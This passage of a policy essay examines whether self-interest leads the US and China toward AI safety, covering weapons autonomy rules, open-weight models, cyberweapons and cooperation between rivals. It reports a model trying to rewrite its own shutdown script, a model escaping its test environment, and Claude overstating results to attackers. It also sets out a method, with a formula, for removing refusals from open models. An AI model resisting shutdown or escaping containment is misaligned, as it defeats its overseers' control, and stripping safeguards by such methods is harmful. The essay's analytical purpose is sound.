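| Correct alarms | about 10 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 90 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 92% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but on the quiet day a crew that fires at every alarm shoots at ten friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 Iraq war, but only nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. A system that mistook just one in 10,000 of those flights for hostile would still have endangered four friendly aircraft. Military exercises can hide this problem because organisers fill them with attacks to give the crews something to do. A detector that performs well in an exercise may therefore be dangerous on an ordinary patrol, where attacks are rare.

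Nuclear warning is the extreme case because no nuclear attack has occurred in the missile age, so every alarm has been false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

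The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. A missile that homes in on a tank its crew has picked is only semi-autonomous. A Patriot in automatic mode, with a crew who can override it, is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories and that this can lead to dangerous oversights.

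The directive requires designers to make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it does not require a "human in the loop", contrary to a common belief. The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander could arguably comply by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, then letting the weapon find the targets itself.

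The testing rules are more exact:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Operators need to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
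- After a change to the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

These rules would make sense to an officer with no interest in ethics. The directive's definition of "failure" covers jamming, decoys and enemy hacking as well as software errors. The directive aims to cut unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so never firing is not an acceptable way to avoid mistakes.

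Three senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they reach the troops. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The exemptions are broad. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if they fire at objects rather than people. This exemption seems to cover the Patriot, which killed three allied airmen in 2003, though such systems must still pass the tests.

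The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the separate rules on testing and human judgment. The U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). After the directive was updated in 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss which systems it had reviewed. The directive also excludes cyber weapons. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, officials usually apply the directive's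 definition to the drone or missile, although the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be making the more important choice.

### Faster, but still under control

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules, though it may not reflect practice. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment.

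Trump's memorandum reflects the military's wish for both speed and reliability. It requires officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that every AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" here means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. Agencies must prioritise research on all four qualities. The administration regards earlier AI rules as "undue bureaucracy" but still wants this research, which is good evidence that wanting alignment does not require shared ethics.

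Part of the control the White House wants is over its suppliers. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that soldiers depend on. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the dispute behind this clause. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after it refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon saw what Anthropic considered a safety measure as a part of the weapon that someone else controlled. Pakistani officials had a similar worry about American nuclear locks, which they suspected might contain a hidden switch.

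A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to argue that haste would hurt America's own interests. Gallego (2026) warned that hurried testing could lead to friendly fire. If an accident killed civilians in a host country, the United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights there. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick an unreliable American weapon into causing such an accident, even outside battle. The letter shows what a critic thought might persuade the Pentagon, but it does not prove that the Pentagon was persuaded.

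The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. The mission Vincent quotes from the memo concerns speed, scale and cost. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

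### What Chinese officers and engineers write

The PLA has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders study what its officers and researchers publish. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, by CSET, drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these authors worried about using AI in war before they could trust it. They feared that it might hit friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war, and that it would fight less well. They also thought the PLA's testing standards were too weak. Gallego has much the same worries, although these authors work for the force he most wants to deter.

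Those articles predate the boom in large language models. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), examined more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the PLA. Most of this work is about speed. Its writers want AI to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and one major general has written of "instant kills".

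Researchers in the same literature openly acknowledge technical weaknesses. Real combat data is scarce, especially for fighting underwater and in the air. Their remedies include simulated data and algorithms that can learn from a few examples. But a weapon trained on simulated battles can pass tests based on the same simulations and then fail in a real battle. Other authors worry about hidden backdoors, fake signals and maps that an enemy might feed to a PLA system, and hallucinations. Some warn that AI will make mistakes no human would make, which officers may miss because they are hard to imagine.

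The Chinese writers mostly discuss human control in terms of the officer's competence. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users must understand its limits and the PLA must settle in advance who is accountable. Another concern is the "information cocoon", in which a commander considers only the options the system offers. Researchers propose giving officers more training and adapting the system's recommendations to the officer's task and the level of uncertainty. This modest kind of explainability makes the options easier to compare, but an officer may still not know why the model produced them.

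Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI acting outside human control or escalating a conflict, which is surprising given CSET's results. PLA authors may have lost interest in escalation, but the two studies also covered different publications, and CSET's included work by academics outside the armed forces. When the newer articles do discuss escalation, they sometimes attribute the risk to other countries. Three scholars warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start a war abroad, but their example was an unnamed "hegemonic country", clearly the United States.

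RAND's search also found no articles devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", although China's civilian regulators focus much of their effort on political content. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will be loyal. Another possibility is that officers see little use for content control in software that plans supply routes.

Journals are an uncertain guide to doctrine, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers write partly to win funding and promotion, and the PLA is unlikely to let them describe its most sensitive failures. An article about hallucination can prove that its author knows about the problem without proving that any brigade has turned down a system because of it. The evidence best supports the general claim that Chinese specialists see unreliable AI as a military handicap, because both studies found this, in different years, and the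 specialists had little need to impress foreigners.

### Would a distrustful party prefer machines?

China kept its warheads in a mountain because it feared disloyal officers, and the same fear could lead it to use AI with fewer human checks. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption continues in the PLA's high command, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. An AI system cannot take a bribe or defect. Nor would it refuse an order out of conscience, as the commander of the 38th Army did in 1989.

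Nouwens presents this as a distant possibility. She reports that political risk, bias, unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data are all obstacles. A suspicious leader would have further reasons to hesitate. The engineers who train and maintain the system would hold some of the power that generals hold now, and the leader might find it harder to tell whether they had abused it. An obedient system would also carry out a mistaken order at once. Petrov's judgment was useful to the Soviet leadership because he did not treat the computer's warning as an instruction.

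The Soviet Union faced a version of this choice with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), recounts that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but did not build it. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, kept a few people in the process:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
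2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether the links to the military high command had gone dead.
4. If all these conditions held, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets.
5. The rockets flew across the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

So a regime that watched its officers closely still left the decisive step to several of them. But it had automated much of the rest, and the crew would have had very little time or information to decide whether to refuse. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that its automation made war less likely by giving leaders more time to think. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died.

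Perimeter only partly tests Nouwens's idea, because it was designed to keep working after the leaders died, not to bypass disloyal officers. Most of the public account also comes from former insiders, who may have had reason to stress the human role. Still, Perimeter suggests that distrust of officers and distrust of machines can push a regime in opposite directions, and that a regime may keep people in place because it fears an uncontrollable machine more than disloyal officers.

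### Jamming pushes people out of the loop

In Ukraine, battlefield conditions push both sides to automate their drones. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of them need a continuous link to a human pilot, and if jamming, hills or distance breaks it, the drone falls or drifts off course. A single attack by a small drone can also occupy three to six people, which is another reason to let software do more.

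Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone disabled by jamming has failed. The obvious fix is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. Suppose jamming brings down 70 of every 100 piloted drones, and the other 30 hit the right target. If 100 autonomous drones would hit 60 right targets and 5 wrong ones, the commander gains 30 correct hits but also makes 5 mistakes. He would refuse if the mistakes were his own tanks, and probably accept if they were empty trucks. If they were civilians, his interest in a reliable weapon would not decide the question.

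CSIS is inconsistent about how far Russia has gone. It describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous and says Russia already fields such systems, but also writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy. It is safer to say that software that recognises targets and helps a drone navigate is routine in the war in Ukraine, while a drone that takes a goal and works out everything else by itself is still some way off. Russia's government has been open about its preferences. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat at the United Nations in 2023, who acknowledged that many delegations put human control first and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

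An army can keep some control over a weapon it cannot contact by programming it to end its mission after ten minutes, say, or when it leaves a marked area. This is essentially what the directive's rule on time and place requires. But jamming can also corrupt satellite navigation, and a drone with the wrong position may keep going after it crosses the boundary. The limits also don't prevent it from attacking the wrong target inside the area.

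Once one side automates, caution becomes riskier for its rival. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", though it wants the United States to experiment in its own exercises and evaluate the results systematically. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion. Armies will probably keep testing whether their drones hit the right targets, because they need to know. The safety measure they are most likely to drop is human approval of each strike, since it slows a weapon down and becomes impossible when the communications link fails.

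### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They did not sign a joint text, define "control" or set up any way to check it.

The statement required no visible change from either side because it recorded what both already wanted. The United States had committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for such decisions. China kept most of its warheads in storage, and its leadership would not willingly share the decision with its own generals, let alone a machine. The statement still had some value as a step towards a norm. Earlier in 2024, American officials had publicly urged China to make such a commitment, and either government can now quote the other's words back to it.

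Later events do not show that the Lima statement has constrained anyone. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's main directive on AI in national security and its guidance. A framework that accompanied Biden's directive had forbidden agencies to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. The repeal is unlikely to mean that Trump wants a machine to make that decision, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports on a Senate bill that would bar AI from doing so. But a government that regarded the statement as a serious obligation might have publicly replaced the rule.

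The understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026 is broader, because it also covers conventional war, but it has a weaker basis. The only public record of it is his account of a conversation, and AsiaOne reports that he worded it in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out Patriots that fire automatically at incoming missiles and the automatic guns that defend warships, while the second would rule out nothing that Washington or Beijing is known to want.

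Earlier that year, in February 2026, China, Russia and the United States were among the military powers that refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI, as CIGI notes. Ten days after Bessent's interview, the Pentagon issued its deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither decision contradicts the narrow version of the understanding, which is a further sign of how little it requires.

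Even a written version of either statement would cover the final decision but not the information behind it. An AI system might report an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president or a party chairman four minutes to approve it. A human would still make the decision, but base rates suggest the alarm would almost certainly be false.

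## Which dangers does self-interest leave uncovered?

Generals test their drones because a faulty one may kill their own soldiers. They have less reason to care when the people at risk live abroad, or when a precaution would give a rival an advantage. In AI, self-interest protects people least when companies publish the weights of powerful models, when states build tools for cyberattacks, and when a laboratory would have to slow down while its rivals carry on.

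### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A model's weights are a file of numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Once other people have copied the file, Moonshot cannot delete their copies or make them install a safer version.

The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights run the model without them unless they add their own. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

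The trained refusals do come with the weights, but users can remove them. One method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found a method that needs no training at all. They gave harmful and harmless requests to 13 open chat models and recorded the numbers inside each model as it read them. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, *r*, which the model seemed to use to mark a request as one to refuse. With *r* scaled to length 1, they removed it from the model's internal state *x* at every step:

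*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

The models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. Newer models may store refusals in a more complex way, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) still describes safeguards on open models as often easy to remove. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap holds, a closed laboratory that withholds a dangerous hacking model delays criminals' access to similar abilities by about half a year.

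### What China gains from giving models away

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". China has several reasons to want this, most of them commercial or strategic.

Free models attract users. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare, an American magazine on law and national security. OpenRouter attracts programmers looking for cheap models, so the figure overstates China's share of all AI use, but the growth is still striking. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the Chinese companies' strategy to the way Huawei sold telephone networks: they give away the weights, sell products around them,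 and keep the customers who come to depend on them.

Open release also helps with China's shortage of chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese founders think China is about two years behind the United States in computing power. A user in Brazil who runs a Chinese model on a Brazilian server does not need a chip in China. Cheung and Wang add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for.

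DeepSeek also argues that open weights let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. This is a safety benefit. Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, the US government's testers could run the model on their own servers and find its weaknesses. But inspecting a model after release cannot protect anyone from copies that criminals already have.

Almost none of these benefits would shrink if a stranger used the model to rob a hospital in Ohio. Others would bear the damage, and China would give it little weight against millions of new users.

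### The export controls of October 2026

Chinese officials do worry about open weights. In the summer of 2026 they discussed possible restrictions on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, takes these talks as a sign that Beijing is increasingly concerned about its own models' hacking abilities. Chinese evidence supported the concern. Concordia AI had reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

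On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence, and anything already in the public domain would be exempt. Licensing cannot recall a model that has already been released, such as Kimi K3.

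The distinction between downloading a model and using it online makes sense for safety, because a company that serves a model from its own computers can screen requests and cut off a user who asks for malware. It also makes sense for a government that wants to keep valuable technology at home while its companies earn money abroad. The draft fits this second purpose better, because its outright export bans would protect Chinese secrets. They would cover core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes. The ministry did give one reason that concerns public safety, the danger of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself, but it described this as a threat to critical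 infrastructure and national security, not to people in other countries.

Observers disagreed about whether the controls would end open release. Concordia AI wrote in its October briefing that they were "not the end of open weight". Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was letting releases continue while making clear that it could stop them. Two weeks before the proposal, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. Similar predictions had circulated since January 2025, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that the releases had continued.

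Early evidence supports Concordia AI's view on the general question. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week of the proposal, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. But Fedasiuk may be right about the strongest models. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

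On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its new policy for managing severe risks. None of the Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index had published one. A model that DeepSeek approves for its online service will need a separate approval before the company releases the weights (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). DeepSeek took some of its red lines from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so published safety research has influenced a leading developer's policy without any law requiring it.

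Under its policy, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest one that people can already download. This is reasonable for a single decision, because a model no more dangerous than its competitors adds little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly stronger than the last, and the level of danger that counts as normal could keep rising.

### Banned at home, useful abroad

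Cyberweapons are the clearest example of a tool that governments want for themselves and fear in anyone else's hands. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned about American models, and the United States has issued its own warnings about Chinese hacking. In February 2024 the United States and several allies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had gained lasting access to American energy, water and transport networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and a few of the attacks succeeded. Beijing denies carrying out such attacks, and Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the subject, but the report on Volt Typhoon does not rely on Anthropic's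 account.

China's rules on software flaws show how the same reporting system can serve both domestic safety and foreign attack. Since 2021, companies that learn of a flaw in their products have had to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. This helps China repair its own networks. But *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how such reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which could use a flaw against foreign systems before everyone has fixed it.

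AI developers face the same temptation. AsiaOne reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. A government would want a second Mythos if it feared falling behind in attack and defence, but not if it worried only about accidents.

MiniMax provided an example in December 2026. While testing its new model, M4, the company found that the model could combine software flaws to escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version but offered them to a small number of approved research institutions in China (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The restriction helps protect against criminals, but it doesn't protect foreigners if one of those institutions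 works for the PLA. It also leaves foreigners less able to defend themselves than the Chinese institutions that have the full model.

The United States does much the same. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models because of the models' hacking capabilities. The controls, which the department later lifted, limited who could use the models but not what Anthropic could build. American agencies also have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw they discover or keep it secret for their own operations. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, to the United States and Israel.

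Self-interest gives Washington and Beijing a reason to improve the security of their attack tools, but no reason to want fewer of them. Each government can therefore have an excellent record of keeping these tools from outsiders while building more.

### Why neither side slows down alone

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook", Lee reports. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. The two governments can't both be right about whom a slowdown would favor, but each one's belief is enough to make it refuse.

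The Chinese reading is easier to understand if one side starts ahead. Suppose China is six months behind. If both countries stop for a year, China is still six months behind when they resume. If China stops alone, it falls eighteen months behind. If the United States stops alone, China roughly catches up within the year, at the rate in Gan's scenario. A joint pause therefore preserves an American lead, and Beijing would want it only if it thought the danger was worse than staying behind for another year.

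American chip policy makes the offer look worse. Amodei has long supported limits on chip sales to China. Another article in Lawfare, based on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, recommends reinforcing those limits to keep the United States ahead, and cooperating where staying ahead is not the aim. An American can sincerely support both, but a Chinese official is likely to notice that the United States is asking China to slow down while also trying to force it to.

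That suspicion is not evidence that the danger is invented. Anthropic has also accepted some delay itself. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that it had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

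Anthropic therefore delays its largest project by at least 42 days, and the world gains about 6% of that, or two to three days. The gain is small probably partly because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and the delay does not apply to its competitors. Two or three days is not much if the aim is to gain time. It is a less useful measure of what six weeks of security work might achieve, since one laboratory can make its own model harder to steal without slowing anyone else.

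A government has reason not to go first, because it bears most of the burden of its own delay, while the benefit depends on what everyone else does. At their September summit, Trump and Xi did not agree to slow anything. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

### Do these harms come home?

An optimist can reply that harm from AI crosses borders. Hackers in Nigeria who download a Chinese model can use it to rob a bank in Guangzhou, and a virus designed with one can reach Shanghai. The Lawfare article on cooperation makes a version of this argument, suggesting that neither government will probably be happy once everyone on the planet can have a powerful hacking machine.

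A state can still gain from releasing a dangerous model even if it suffers some of the harm. China's economy is about a sixth of the world's. Suppose releasing a model brings China benefits worth 20, while criminals who use it cause damage of 90 worldwide. If the damage falls in proportion to the size of each economy, China gains 20 and loses 15, so it releases the model and the world is 70 worse off. A state can also reduce its share of the damage by repairing its own systems first, which is easier if its companies have to report every flaw within 48 hours.

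The argument works best for biological weapons. A contagious virus that killed one person in a hundred everywhere would kill about 14 million people in China, a loss far greater than any benefit from having Chinese models widely downloaded. Beijing therefore has a strong selfish reason to stop its companies from publishing a model that could help a terrorist make such a virus. Chinese officials seem to be taking more notice. An earlier official white paper on arms control mentioned the danger of combining AI with chemicals but not with biology, while Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology as well. Even so, a government may refuse to believe that a model could help make such a virus, and the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon even though an outbreak could have spread back to Soviet cities.

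The argument from self-interest is only partly convincing for an AI that escapes control and copies itself. Such a system could run on Chinese servers as easily as on American ones, so China has reason to fear it. But, as in the models of AI races, China's own caution protects it much less if an American laboratory might release such a system anyway.

Leaked cyberweapons have already tested the argument. In April 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, a secret US National Security Agency tool for breaking into Windows computers. A month later the WannaCry attack, which Washington blamed on North Korea, used it and disrupted British hospitals and Chinese universities. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Neither the United States nor Russia gave up such tools, just as the Soviet Union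 kept making anthrax after the Sverdlovsk leak.

Many other harms never affect the state that made the tool. A fraud that imitates the voices of Portuguese grandchildren does not hurt China, and neither does a surveillance system that a Chinese company sells to another government, or a spying operation that works as planned. The state may not even regard these results as harm.

### When obedience is the danger

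The dangers discussed so far come from states that do too little about AI safety. A state that completely solved the problem of controlling AI for its own purposes could also become more dangerous to everyone else.

In war and spying, better alignment could make a rival's AI more dangerous to its enemies. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings to the attackers and claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic thought this was still an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. From the attackers' point of view these were alignment failures, and a method that made the model report honestly to whoever was using it would have made the campaign more effective. Similarly, preventing a rival's drone from hitting its own side reduces accidents, which is good for both countries, but also makes the drone a better weapon against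 the rival's enemies.

The effect on dictatorship could last longer. A ruler needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom might refuse to obey. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. One refusal is not always enough. In Beijing in 1989, the commander of the 38th Army refused his orders, but other units obeyed theirs. Even so, a ruler with machines that reliably did these jobs would have to worry about far fewer people refusing.

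There is some evidence that less capable AI already helps governments suppress unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), compared records of unrest in different parts of China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Facial recognition only finds people, but an AI agent could also read their messages and draft the charges against them, without leaking the file to a journalist as a human official might.

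Honest AI could even fix a weakness of autocracies, which is that their leaders get too few truthful reports from below. A system that reported accurately, but only to the leadership, would help the ruling party notice public anger early, whether it then removed a corrupt mayor or arrested the people complaining about him.

None of this makes a permanent dictatorship inevitable. Even with obedient machines, an ageing leader's succession could be contested, and a rival who seized the control codes could turn the machines against him. The engineers who maintain the machines might also refuse to cooperate. But each of these is a weaker check than an army whose officers may refuse orders.

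Elected governments have a milder form of the same temptation. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to remove safeguards against domestic mass surveillance, and a president who wanted to get around the courts would also find obedient AI agents useful. Under an elected government, though, judges, legislators and newspapers can still object, unless the agents help silence them.

The six practices offer little protection here. A police state could test its models thoroughly, keep a working stop button, report every fault to the leadership and prevent theft of its models. Those measures keep AI under human control, which in a police state means control by the police.

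## Can one state speed up its rival's adoption of safety measures?

A state has a selfish reason to want its rival's AI to stay under control, because an agent that escapes in one country can reach computers in the other. The state could wait for its rival to learn from its own accidents, or it could try to speed up the rival's adoption of safety measures by publishing safety research, writing scientific reports and technical standards with the rival, warning it about incidents, or helping its engineers directly. The hard part is making sure that this help mostly improves safety.

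### What rivals gain and risk by cooperating

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why rivals work together on strategic technology. Some risks cross borders, so the United States and China have agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrencies. A leading state may share a safety device because it benefits when others use it, as the United States did when it described its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. Rivals may want to be less afraid of each other, which is why the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than a single country wants to pay.

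Against these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues set four risks:

- *The work may make AI more capable everywhere.* Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more useful as well as safer.
- *The rival may catch up.* It may learn more from the project than the leader does.
- *Other secrets may leak.* Researchers who estimate what a hacking model could do to a power grid have to know the grid's weak points.
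- *The partner may cheat.* It could plant a backdoor in software that both sides use, or misuse shared computers.

They then apply the four risks to four areas of work. They judge two areas easier for rivals: verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, and protocols, meaning written procedures and standards. Shared infrastructure and methods of evaluation are harder, though Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid them. Here is how their reasoning applies to one protocol and one evaluation:

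| Risk | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Testing a model's hacking ability together |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Very small, since the partners write down what they already know | Small, though developers may start training for a high score |
| Rival catches up | Very small, for the same reason | Serious, since the rival learns how to get the best performance out of a model |
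| Other secrets leak | Small if the definition stays general | Serious, since the questions show what the testers know about attacks |
| Partner cheats | No access to AI systems, but a partner may push for wording that favours it | Serious, since the partner may get access to the model and the test computers |

The joint test does badly mainly because of its subject. A joint test of whether models invent facts would reveal no military secrets.

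Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of each area for others to study, which limits what a government can conclude from their ranking. For example, a shared definition of an incident is safe largely because the rival learns nothing new from it. It would let Chinese and American regulators count the same events and compare their reports, but it would not make any agent easier to stop.

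Other standards could do more. Countries have long written common standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own designs secret, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest something similar for protecting a model's weights. Both countries would gain if it were harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. But it would also be harder for their own spies, so an intelligence agency might quietly oppose shared standards. States can also bend standards to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese participants have done this in telecommunications, but they regard such abuse as the exception.

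Verification matters most for holding back development, because self-interest supports that practice least. If each country could check how much computing power the other used to train a model, neither would have to trust the other's word that it had paused. The check need not reveal the model, just as the Open Skies treaty limits the resolution of aerial photographs. But the technology is immature, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. A government that helped design the checking device might build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

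### Which methods travel by description?

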